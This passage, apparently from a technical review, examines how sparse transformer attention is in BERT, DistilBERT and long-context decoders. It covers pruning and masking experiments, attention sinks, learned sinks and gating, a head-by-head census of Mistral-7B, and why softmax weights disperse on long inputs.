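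The exact sizes of the remaining weights also matter little. Ji and colleagues removed the weights below 0.001 and rounded the rest to a few values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. With three bits per weight (eight possible values), RoBERTa's question-answering score fell by 0.8% and BERT's by 1.5%.

### Does it matter which weights remain?

These tests kept the largest weights, or nearly so. If BERT could work with any small set of connections, the tests would show only that it needs few connections, and the positions of the large weights would be unimportant. Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022), in *Breaking BERT*, compared several ways of choosing the connections. They started from a pretrained BERT, imposed a mask that blocked most of the attention matrix, and fine-tuned the model with the mask in place. Each mask left an average of about two connections per token:

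- Syntax: each word connects to the words it is grammatically linked to.
- Similarity: words connect if they have similar meanings, as measured by a separate set of word vectors.
- Neighbour: each token connects to the one before it and the one after it.
- Random: the connections are drawn at random.

All four masks had the same sparsity for a given text. Sparsity averaged 78% on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which has short inputs, and 94% on deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, which has longer ones. The third task was sentiment analysis.

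Masking only the top layers made little difference, whichever connections remained. Brahma and colleagues ran the grammar task five times per setting, and masking up to the top four layers almost always gave results indistinguishable from those with full attention. Masking more layers reduced performance significantly, and masking lower layers reduced it more than masking the same number of upper layers. Masking hurt performance most on the sentence-pair task, where a model with more than a few masked layers often did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

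The choice of connections affected performance, but less than the number of masked layers did. The neighbour mask preserved performance best overall, and where the masks differed, the random one was usually the worst. This may be partly because random connections split a text into separate groups of tokens, and no information can pass between groups in the masked layers. On the sentence-pair task, the random masks produced an average of more than nine groups. The neighbour and syntax masks always connect the whole text. In another experiment that combined several patterns, removing the neighbour connections hurt performance most. The sentence-pair task also needed a few global tokens, which connect to every other token.

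The pruning tests and the masks suggest that BERT depends on particular connections as well as on a minimum number of them. Without retraining, the models tolerated losing about 80% of their attention weights as long as the largest ones remained. Masks chosen in advance significantly reduced performance when they covered most of the layers, even after fine-tuning. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the masks were sparser than 80% and every head in a layer had to use the same one. Brahma and colleagues did not test a mask that keeps BERT's largest weights at the same sparsity, which would have separated the effect of which connections are kept from the effect of how many are kept.

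A model trained under such restrictions from the start can adapt to them much better. Brahma and colleagues also pretrained BERT models from scratch in which each head attended only to nearby tokens and learned the width of its window. One of these models reached 81.4% accuracy on the sentence-pair task at 76% sparsity, compared with 82.9% with full attention. The connections a trained BERT relies on therefore depend partly on its training, and a different BERT could solve the task almost as well using other connections.

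### What this implies for DistilBERT

Apparently no one has published a count of the near-zero attention weights in DistilBERT, or of the keys its heads need to reach a given coverage. Any figure for DistilBERT therefore has to be inferred from BERT, its teacher.

The strongest reason to expect similar attention in DistilBERT and BERT is that DistilBERT started from copied BERT layers. When Sanh and colleagues started from random weights instead, the average score on the GLUE language tasks fell by 3.69 points, more than when they left out any one part of the training objective. The penalty on differences between the two models' internal vectors should also make their attention more similar, because each layer computes its attention weights from those vectors.

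The similar entropies of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 support the inference, with some reservations. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found that about 36% of the attention in DistilGPT-2's second layer went to the previous token, compared with about 24% in GPT-2's.

BERT and DistilBERT may be closer to each other in ability than GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 are. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) tested both pairs on the two-name task that DistilGPT-2 usually got wrong, and measured how far each model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one. This margin fell from 5.27 in BERT to 3.69 in DistilBERT, and from 3.26 in GPT-2 to −0.29 in DistilGPT-2.

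Most of DistilBERT's attention weights are therefore probably small, with many heads giving half of their attention to a few tokens and some attending much more widely. But BERT's percentages can't be assumed to hold for DistilBERT, which has half as many layers. If distillation preserved some classes of heads better than others, the overall average would shift even if each surviving head stayed the same.

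The pruning result is even less certain to carry over. *Distilled Circuits* found that student models often rely more heavily on fewer components, so removing one does more harm. *Dodrio* (2021), which presents a tool for visualising attention, found that all of DistilBERT's heads were important, whereas in BERT the heads in earlier layers tended to matter more than the rest. With less redundancy, DistilBERT might lose more performance than BERT when 80% of its attention weights are set to zero.

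## How sparse is attention in large models with long inputs, and does sparsity grow with length?

In 2023, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues reported in *H2O* that more than 95% of the attention weights were near zero in almost every layer of OPT, a family of decoders from Meta that read at most 2,048 tokens. Many newer models accept 128,000 tokens or more. Whether their attention gets sparser as the input grows depends on what "sparser" means:

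- A smaller share of the keys holds most of the attention.
- A smaller number of keys holds most of the attention.
- A selection of fixed size, such as the 1,000 largest weights, leaves out less attention, so its tail mass shrinks.

As a text gets longer, the share of keys needed to cover a given fraction of the attention weight can fall while the number needed rises. If 90% coverage takes 100 of 1,000 keys in a short text and 500 of 10,000 in a long one, the share has halved but the number has grown fivefold. The top 100 keys in the long text then cover less than 90%, so a selection of that size misses more of the attention weight than it did in the short text. A useful baseline is a row whose logits are independent draws from one normal distribution. In that case, the share stays the same at every length, and the number of keys grows in proportion to the length.

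### Large weights stay few

Yang and Li studied five open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on Wikipedia documents of about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They counted the attention weights above a tenth of the largest in the same row, which avoids the automatic rise in sparsity that a fixed threshold would show on longer texts. For every head measured at three or more lengths, they estimated how fast this count grows with length.

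| Model | Heads whose number of large weights grows more slowly than the input |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.05% |

The figures of 96 to 99.9% are percentages of heads, not of near-zero weights. The criterion is also lenient. The longest inputs were 32 times as long as the shortest, so a head with 20 times as many large weights on the longest inputs would still pass. The counts of large weights are more informative. Heads that concentrate on the first token or on a few other positions typically have one to seven large weights. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS have more heads with broad attention, and their typical counts at the longest inputs are 12 to 19. A check on eight Project Gutenberg books gave similar percentages of heads for the three models tested, between 98.9% and 99.4%.

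The number of keys needed for a given coverage was much less predictable. Yang and Li predicted it at 128,000 tokens from how the weights fall off, largest to smallest, at 4,000 tokens. The prediction was off by more than a factor of 1.5, the limit they had set in advance. One reason is that a row's largest weight changes with length. It can fall while the number of large weights stays small, and a count relative to the largest weight does not reflect that fall.

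Their paper also derives a condition under which a fixed number of keys is enough at any length. Suppose that at every rank $j$ the weights satisfy

$$A_{(j)}\le c\,A_{(1)}\,j^{-\gamma}$$

with constants $c$ and $\gamma>1$. The number of keys needed for a given coverage then has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the row. If the weights instead fall no faster than $j^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma<1$, up to a constant factor, the number has to keep growing, at least in proportion to $L^{1-\gamma}$. Two artificial rows, with weights exactly proportional to $j^{-2}$ and $j^{-0.5}$, show how different the cases are:

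| Measure | Weights proportional to $j^{-2}$ | Weights proportional to $j^{-0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights above a tenth of the largest, at both lengths | 3 | 99 |
| Largest weight, 4,096 keys | 0.61 | 0.008 |
| Largest weight, 131,072 keys | 0.61 | 0.001 |
| Keys for 90% coverage, 4,096 keys | 6 | about 3,300 |
| Keys for 90% coverage, 131,072 keys | 6 | about 106,000 |

The number of large weights does not grow in either row, so both would pass Yang and Li's test. But coverage takes six keys at any length in one row and about 81% of the keys in the other. The slow growth in the five models could therefore occur whether coverage takes a few keys or most of them.

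### The share of keys falls, but their number rises

The most direct evidence on coverage comes from a method for speeding up text generation. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *MOIRA*, divide the input into pages of 64 consecutive tokens. For each new token, their method estimates how much attention every page would receive and reads only the fewest pages that reach a target. With a target of 98%, they recorded the share of pages read at five input lengths. Multiplying the shares by the lengths gives the approximate number of keys:

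| Input length in tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, share | Llama-3.1-8B, keys | Qwen3-4B, share | Qwen3-4B, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 42% | 3,400 | 49% | 4,000 |
| 16,000 | 37% | 6,000 | 43% | 7,000 |
| 32,000 | 31% | 10,000 | 39% | 13,000 |
| 64,000 | 16% | 10,000 | 25% | 16,000 |
| 130,000 | 15% | 20,000 | 21% | 27,000 |

From the shortest to the longest input, the length grew about 16-fold, while the number of keys needed to cover most of the attention grew six- to sevenfold. Attention therefore became sparser in the sense that a smaller share of the keys held most of it, but not in the sense of needing fewer keys. The tail mass outside a selection of fixed size did not shrink either. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 3,400 keys were enough for 98% coverage at 8,000 tokens, but at 130,000 tokens a selection of that size would typically leave out more than 2% of the attention. The tail mass would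 shrink only if the selection grew with the text, for example by always keeping 42% of the keys.

The exact numbers are less certain than the trend. The method estimates the attention on each page from a summary of its keys. It also reads whole pages, so selecting one important token means reading the other 63 tokens on its page, and in Llama-3.1-8B four heads share each selection. All this tends to raise the number of keys read. The texts may also affect the results. The share for Llama-3.1-8B fell slowly up to 32,000 tokens and then halved by 64,000, possibly because the documents changed. At about 130,000 tokens, the same setting read 19.6% of the pages on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tests, compared with 15% here.

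For shorter inputs, Nguyen and Nguyen also computed coverage from the exact weights. On 60 requests from LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents, Llama-3.1-8B needed an average of 21.6% of the input to reach 95% coverage. The first layer needed 68%, and several others only 9%. Yang and Li found so few large weights in this same model. Evidently a few keys get large weights, while many keys with small weights together hold a good part of the attention.

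*Double-P* (2026) also reports that a fixed number of keys was often not enough. With Quest, an earlier method for selecting keys, 91.9% of LongBench samples did not reach 95% coverage at the recommended budget of 8,192 tokens. Quest ranks keys by an approximate score, so part of the shortfall may come from choosing the wrong ones.

### Accuracy with 5% of the keys

Models often perform well with far fewer keys than 95% coverage would take. Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CSAttention*, tested this with a method that prepares its search while the model reads the input. It sorts the queries of the input into clusters and stores a list of the best-matching keys for each. When the model generates a new token, the method looks up the nearest clusters and combines their lists to choose the keys. On 14 LongBench datasets, Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly all of its performance with about 5% of the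 keys, while other methods with a similar budget lost more:

| Method | Average LongBench score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 52.41 |
| CSAttention | 52.04 |
| PQCache | 49.79 |
| H2O | 45.11 |
| MagicPIG | 43.10 |
| SparQ | 41.79 |

The best and worst of these methods differ by ten points, which shows that it matters which 5% of the keys a method keeps. Song and colleagues measured the quality of that choice by recall, the share of the keys with the largest weights that a method finds. On four of the tasks, accuracy rose and fell with recall, most clearly when the method kept very few keys.

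Keeping more than 5% of the keys did not raise the average score in these tests, which was 51.80 with 15% of the keys and 51.87 with 20%. However, those runs searched for new keys only every four or eight tokens, while the 5% run searched at every token. When the 5% run searched at every second token, its score dropped to 50.81, so the larger selections may have made up for the less frequent searches.

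The "95% sparsity" in this experiment is the share of keys that the method skips, not the share of weights near zero, and the skipped keys may hold a good deal of attention. Nguyen and Nguyen's figure of 21.6% for 95% coverage suggests that selecting 5% of the keys often leaves out more than 5% of the attention in the same model, although selecting single tokens takes fewer keys than selecting pages to cover the same attention. The small loss on LongBench means that these tasks, on average, did not depend much on the skipped keys.

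The share of keys a model can do without depends on the model's size. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, keeping exactly the keys with the largest weights for each generated token. On a hard subset of RULER with inputs of 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 60 to 38 when it could use only one key in 50, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed within three points of its score with all keys. Models that combine ordinary attention with cheaper kinds of layers, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, lost little at any size, but their other layers can also carry information about the input.

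Joshi and colleagues found that models coped about equally well at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens when attention was limited to one key in five or one in 50. They tested this on LOFT, a benchmark of retrieval and question answering. If longer inputs made attention sparser in a way that mattered for performance, the models should have tolerated a smaller share of keys at the longer length. One key in 50 is about 650 keys at 32,000 tokens and 2,600 at 128,000, but the result does not show that the models needed all 2,600. With only two levels tested, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in the share of keys the models could tolerate.

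Accuracy is an indirect measure of sparsity because tasks differ so much in the share of keys they need. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) measured the share needed for 95% of a model's full performance on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A tiny fraction was enough to find a sentence hidden in a long text, while counting words took nearly 9%. Models also get worse at retrieval on longer inputs even when they use all their keys, so *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) found that neither a fixed number nor a fixed share of keys predicted accuracy across lengths.

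### Does training on longer texts make attention sparser?

Muhtar and colleagues varied the length of the training texts, whereas the studies above gave longer inputs to models already trained. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of at most 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, gave every model the same amount of computation, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. In their main test, they ran every model on unseen texts of 8,192 tokens and measured count sparsity at thresholds of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. Models trained on longer sequences had higher sparsity at all three thresholds and lower average entropy in their attention weights.

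Most of the models in this test were given texts far longer than any they were trained on, 32 times longer for the model trained on 256 tokens. Language models often behave erratically beyond their training length, so the differences in sparsity could come from that failure and be poor evidence of how the models attend to texts they can handle.

The other weakness affects only the highest threshold, $10^{-3}$. On texts this long, even evenly spread attention counts as almost entirely sparse at that threshold, so a rise in count sparsity can mean that attention has become more spread out. For example, if the last row puts 0.001 on each of 1,000 keys and nothing on the others, 88% of its weights are below the threshold, but this rises to 100% if the row spreads its attention evenly over all 8,192 keys.

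The appendix repeats the measurements on shorter texts, which deals with much of both objections. The table shows how each evaluation length fares. Its third column gives the score of a head with perfectly even attention, leaving out the masked entries:

| Evaluation length | Equal share in the last row | Even head's weights below $10^{-3}$ | Training lengths that cover the text |
|---|---|---|---|
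| 512 | 0.00195 | 0% | 512 to 8,192 |
| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 5% | 1,024 to 8,192 |
| 2,048 | 0.00049 | 76% | 2,048 to 8,192 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 94% | 4,096 and 8,192 |
| 8,192 | 0.00012 | 98.5% | 8,192 only |

At 512 tokens, five of the six models are within their training length and all three thresholds are below the equal share. Muhtar and colleagues report that sparsity still increased consistently with training length, as it did at every other evaluation length. Entropy, which needs no threshold, decreased in the same way. Their formula counts the zeros of the causal mask, but these cannot explain the ranking because they make up the same share of the matrix for every model at a given length. So models trained on longer texts do have more concentrated attention, at least among models of this size.

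The cause is less clear because the number of training steps changed along with sequence length. To keep the computation equal, Muhtar and colleagues used fewer steps for longer sequences, so the model trained on 256 tokens took 32 times as many steps as the one trained on 8,192. Either difference could affect how concentrated attention becomes. Comparing models trained for the same number of steps would help separate the two effects.

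Sparser models were not always better. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), improved from 18.51 at the shortest training length to 14.51 at 2,048 tokens. It was 14.52 at 4,096 and then worsened to 16.30 at 8,192, where attention was sparsest. Muhtar and colleagues suggest that too much sparsity restricts what the model can do. Another possible explanation is the small number of training steps.

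The paper's study of sparsity grew out of the problem that later layers in deep models often contribute little. Earlier research had linked this to the growing variance of the vectors passed from layer to layer. Training on longer sequences lowered this variance, and the paper presents sparse attention as a reason. But its mathematical argument for the effect of length assumes that a head averages evenly over all $T$ tokens, so that the variance of the head's output falls in proportion to $1/T$. Averaging evenly is the opposite of sparse attention, so the lower variance is not independent evidence that attention had become sparser.

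The experiment also doesn't show how sparsity changes when the same model receives a longer input, since it compares different models on texts of equal length. *AdaSplash-2* gives some evidence from a one-billion-parameter model that uses entmax and so produces exact zeros. In this model, trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, the average share of empty 64-by-64 blocks in the attention matrix rose steadily as the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The half of the heads that use no information about token positions were fairly dense at 4,000 tokens and became sparse mainly on longer inputs, especially in the middle and later layers.

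This avoids choosing a threshold, but the two longest inputs again exceed the training length, and a softmax model might behave differently. It also measures only the share of the matrix in use. If that share fell from 20% to 10% while the input became 32 times longer, the average row would use 16 times as many keys.

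## How much attention goes to the first token and separators, and where does the rest go?

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of the input. It is usually the first token in decoders and often the separator in BERT. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention in a 15-billion-parameter decoder. Vig and Belinkov reported a share of 57% in GPT-2. A sink can make a row of attention weights look very sparse even if the head spreads the rest of its attention evenly.

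### How a sink works

The weights in a softmax row add up to 1, so a head always has to attend to something. For example, a head that connects the objects of verbs to their verbs has no verb to find when the query is a preposition, but it still has to distribute its full weight. Spreading the weight evenly would add the average of all the value vectors, which is mostly noise, to the preposition's vector. The head adds less noise if it puts the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

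If the sink has weight $a$ and value $v_s$, the head's output is

$$O=a\,v_s+(1-a)\,\tilde O$$

where $\tilde O$ is the output from the other tokens alone, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. With $a=0.95$ and $v_s$ near zero, the output is only about 5% of $\tilde O$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore treats $1-a$ as an implicit gate, because the weight on a single token scales the whole output up or down.

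A good sink has a small value vector and a key that matches almost every query. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token in Llama-3-8B has a value vector much shorter than average and a key that points in a similar direction to the other tokens' queries. The key also hardly depends on the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to a few extremely large entries in the vectors of sink tokens. The normalization step before each attention layer turns these vectors into nearly the same vector, whatever the original word was.

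### From BERT's separator to the first token

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long. The two separators in each passage together received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were split evenly. Heads in earlier layers favoured the classifier token at the start, and heads in the last layers favoured periods and commas.

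Clark and colleagues doubted that these heads attend to the separator because it collects information about the whole passage for other tokens to use. In these heads, the separators themselves gave over 90% of their attention to separators. In a head that links objects to verbs, most words other than nouns also attended to the separator. They suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. To test this, they computed how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's error. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, small changes in that attention had very little effect.

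Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted decoders to process endless text while storing only the keys and values of recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the last 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on a book was 5,158, so it could no longer predict the text usefully. When it kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues reasoned that training favours the first tokens as sinks because every later token can attend to them.

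BERT hardly responds to small changes in sink attention, while Llama-2 fails without its sinks. These results are compatible because the two tests change different things. Clark and colleagues varied one weight and left the others as they were, which adds or removes a little of the sink's value vector. Removing the sink's key from the softmax also makes all the other weights larger, tenfold if the sink held 0.9. A model can therefore need the sink to take its share of the attention even when the sink's content is almost irrelevant.

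Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding word embeddings, to study when sinks arise. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3 in texts of 64 tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and became more pronounced as training continued. They did not appear when models were trained for the same number of steps on far less data. Among released models, 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL had a sink by this criterion, as did 92% in Llama-2-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. The figure for Llama-3-8B was 91% even on random tokens.

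Their best evidence for the row-sum explanation comes from changing the attention formula. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately and lets a row add up to any amount, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%, and the model predicted text about as well as before. When they divided each sigmoid weight by its row's sum, so that each row again added up to 1, 30% of heads had a sink.

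### Learned sinks and gates in current models

A model's designers can also give heads a dedicated place for unused attention. Gu and colleagues added an extra key to each head, with a value fixed at zero. About 73% of the heads used it as a sink, none used the first token, and the model's error did not rise. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a simpler version, a learned number $b$ for each head that enters only the denominator of the softmax:

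$$A_j=\frac{e^{\ell_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the logit of key $j$, and $b$ is the sink logit. The weights on the real tokens now add up to less than 1, and the remainder contributes nothing to the output. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same method.

Wang (2026) found in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that the learned sink in gpt-oss-20b takes 48% of attention in the layers that attend only to nearby tokens and 34% in the layers that attend to the whole text. A common implementation drops the sink's column after the softmax, so the weights it returns add up to only 0.52 or 0.66 on average. This affects most measures of sparsity, because more weights fall below any fixed threshold and a typical row cannot reach 90% coverage. Researchers have to either count the learned sink as a key or rescale the weights, and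 say which they did.

The learned sink does not always replace the first token. In six of the 12 layers of gpt-oss-20b that attend to the whole text, the first token still received 9 to 17% of the attention. Its value vector was at least as long as a typical one, so Wang concludes that heads use it as content. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests instead that the model uses the first token to add a fixed vector to the output, which a sink without a value vector cannot do. A long value vector fits both explanations. Comparing the vector across texts with different first words would help show which is right. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) also reports that the first token remained a sink in several heads after the developers added a learned sink. They left the learned sink out of their final design.

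Wang's own small models suggest that ordinary models place unused attention on many tokens besides the first. In a model with 350 million parameters, the first token received 11% of the attention. In an otherwise identical model with a learned sink, that sink received 53%. The quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors received 46% of the attention in the first model and 13% in the second. The first model probably used many of these tokens as weak sinks, and a researcher who removes only the first token would miss them.

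Gated attention, the other approach, leaves the softmax unchanged and multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. Qiu and colleagues tested several versions in their 15-billion-parameter model:

| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Computed from the current token, separate for each head and each entry of its output | 4.8% |
| Computed from the current token, one number per head | 7.3% |
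| Computed from the current token, shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4% |
| Computed from the current token, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappeared only when each head could shut off its own output depending on the current token. A gate that could not go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact. This is expected from the mechanism, since a head that can turn itself off with a gate no longer needs a sink. According to Wang, production models have since adopted gated attention.

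Each row of attention weights in a gated model still adds up to 1, but the weights no longer show whether a head is idle. An idle head's weights can be concentrated or diffuse, because a gate near zero suppresses its output either way. Gate values averaged 0.116 in the version with the smallest sink, so a comparison of sparsity between gated and ordinary models should also report the gate values. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that sinks also largely disappear from GPT-2's later layers after extra training for sparse attention, so losing the sink does not have to make attention more diffuse.

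### Removing the sink and measuring again

A simple example shows how much a sink can distort a count. Suppose a row has a weight of 0.9 on the first token and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 99 others, which get about 0.001 each. Without the first token, the rest of the row is perfectly uniform:

| Measure | Whole row | Sink removed, rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights below 0.01 | 99% | 0% |
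| Weights above a tenth of the largest | 1 | 99 |
| Keys for 90% coverage | 1 | 90 |
| Effective number of keys | 2.2 | 99 |
| Gini | 0.89 | 0 |

The sink makes the whole row look concentrated on all five measures. It especially affects a cutoff relative to the largest weight, because the sink's own weight sets that cutoff. Yang and Li counted one to seven large weights in sink-dominated and other concentrated heads, but we can therefore infer little from those counts about how the heads distribute the rest of their attention.

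The remedy is to measure each row twice:

1. Identify the sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) uses the average weight that a token receives from all the queries that can attend to it, and calls the token a sink if this average is far above the usual level.
2. Record the total weight $a$ on the sinks in each row.
3. Remove the sinks and divide the remaining weights by $1-a$, so that they again add up to 1.
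4. Measure the sparsity of the rescaled row, and report it together with $a$.

For entropy, the two results are linked by a formula. If one sink holds $a$ and the rescaled row has entropy $H'$, the whole row has entropy

$$H=-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)+(1-a)H'$$

In the example, $H'$ is 4.60 but contributes only 0.46 to the total of 0.78. Low entropy can thus come from a strong sink, concentrated attention to the other tokens, or both.

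Rescaling works poorly when very little attention remains outside the sink. If the sink holds 0.999, rescaling multiplies the other weights by 1,000 and can reveal a sharp pattern that has almost no effect on the output. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 0.999 also rounds to 1, so subtracting it from 1 gives zero, which can't be used as a divisor. Adding up the remaining weights directly is safer. When averaging over rows, researchers can weight each row by its remaining attention, $1-a$, or leave out rows with less than, say, a tenth of their attention remaining and report how many they left out.

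Rescaling also discards information about how active a head is. The rescaled row describes what the head selects but omits $1-a$, which describes how strongly that selection can affect the output. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies of BERT excluded special tokens, and warns that conclusions from the remaining attention may not be justified if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. Llama-2 fails without its first tokens, which shows that attention to such tokens can matter a great deal.

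### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined where attention goes in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a decoder, using 102,400 queries from four novels cut into 100 windows of 2,048 tokens. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, with the share ranging from 35 to 39% in layers 0 and 13 to 84% in layer 2.

These percentages depend on a broad definition of a sink. Oskin included the token that marks the beginning of the text, the first 64 positions, all newlines, and any key that took more than 5% of a window's attention. Some of these tokens may carry useful content. In layer 2, the beginning-of-text token and the first newline had vectors more than 600 times as long as the median token's, but later newlines had vectors of ordinary length. Because the 60% includes all these kinds of tokens, it is not comparable with the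 46.7% that Qiu and colleagues found for the first token alone.

In the census, the median head gave at least 90% of its attention to sinks for 3.8% of queries. A quarter of the heads did so for at least 22.6% of queries. Rescaled measurements of those heads need particular care because little attention remains for these queries after removing the sinks.

Oskin tested whether sink attention retrieves any information by spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 keys instead. In layers 0 and 8, this harmed the model's predictions more than switching the head off. Switching a head off removes everything it retrieves, whereas moving its sink attention keeps what it retrieves from other tokens and adds an average of nearby values. The added values must therefore have harmed predictions more than the head's normal output helped them. This fits the idea that sinks keep unwanted information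 out, but it does not rule out that the sinks' own values contribute something. Setting those values to zero while keeping the attention weights unchanged would test that directly.

Oskin sorted the remaining 40% of attention by the position and type of the key. The named operations, which Oskin counts as twelve, cover 82.7% of it, and the rest goes to distant function tokens such as commas and articles. Grouped into families, the shares are:

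| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention | Approximate share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% | 7% |
| Function tokens 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% | 7% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% | 2% |
| Tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token or a similar context | 3.4% | 1% |
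| Earlier occurrences of the current token and the tokens before them | 2.5% | 1% |

Half of the non-sink attention is thus local, and the average weight per key falls steeply with distance. After rescaling, the previous token receives 8.1%, each of the seven tokens before it about 2.6%, and each token 17 to 64 positions back about 0.26%. Distant tokens together receive over a third of the non-sink attention, but a query in the middle of the window has about 900 of them, so each receives about 0.04% on average. These figures are averages over all heads, so they do not show how concentrated attention is in any single head.

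Matching text can matter more than distance. A key that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token received 1.7 times the attention that the head usually gave to keys at that distance. The factor was 3.8 when the last two tokens matched and 4.6 when three or more did.

Oskin argues that distant function tokens behave like sinks. If so, about two thirds of Mistral-7B's attention goes to tokens that contribute little. Some of the evidence comes from a rule that copies whatever followed the current token at the place a head attends to. For the 16 heads that attended most to distant function tokens, adding this rule to a simple word-based predictor raised its agreement with Mistral-7B's top prediction by at most 0.14 percentage points. For 16 heads that attended to distant content, the gain was about 1.6 points. However, the test detects only one kind of usefulness. Attention to the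 nearest tokens also added almost nothing, even though Oskin thinks it gathers information for the current position.

Most heads mixed several of these operations. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse, and the median head's main operation accounted for only 23% of its non-sink attention. This is partly because the categories are narrow, so a head whose attention fades smoothly over the last 64 tokens counts as performing five operations. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local, but the other 833 still combined two or more families. Of these, 674 mixed local attention with attention to distant content and function tokens.

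## Why does softmax attention produce near-zero weights?

Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between weights. If two keys in the same row have logits $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$, their weights have the same denominator, which cancels:

$$\frac{A_i}{A_j}=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{e^{\ell_j}}=e^{\ell_i-\ell_j}$$

A logit gap of 6.9 between two keys makes one weight about a thousand times smaller than the other. Doubling the query vector's length doubles every logit gap in the row, which squares every ratio between weights, so a factor of 30 becomes 900. Small weights are therefore easy to produce. Concentrating most of a row's attention on a few keys is harder, because many small weights can add up to a large share, and a longer text has more of them.

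### How far apart the logits have to be

Suppose that all the logits in a row of $L$ keys lie within a range $B$. A key gets the largest possible weight when its logit is at the top of the range and all the others are at the bottom. Each of the others then has $e^{-B}$ times its weight, so

$$A_{\max}\le\frac{1}{1+(L-1)e^{-B}}$$

For one key to reach a weight of $a$, the range has to be at least $\ln(L-1)+\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The same reasoning gives the range that ten keys need to hold 90% of the attention between them:

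| Keys in the row | Range for 0.5 on one key | Range for 0.9 on one key | Range for 0.9 on ten keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| 4,096 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| 131,072 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 11.7 |

Each doubling of the text's length adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the required range of logits. This range is a minimum, because many keys in a real row have logits between the highest and lowest, and the attention they receive increases the range needed.

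### Why attention has to spread out on very long inputs

If the logits' range $B$ stays fixed as the number of tokens $L$ grows, every weight in the row lies between $e^{-B}/L$ and $e^{B}/L$, so all of them shrink in proportion to $1/L$. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this dispersion and prove that it must eventually happen in ordinary transformers. The initial token vectors are bounded because they come from a finite vocabulary. They stay bounded because attention only averages vectors and the small networks between attention layers are continuous functions. The logits therefore have a fixed range at any length, and for any positive threshold there is a length beyond which no weight exceeds it.

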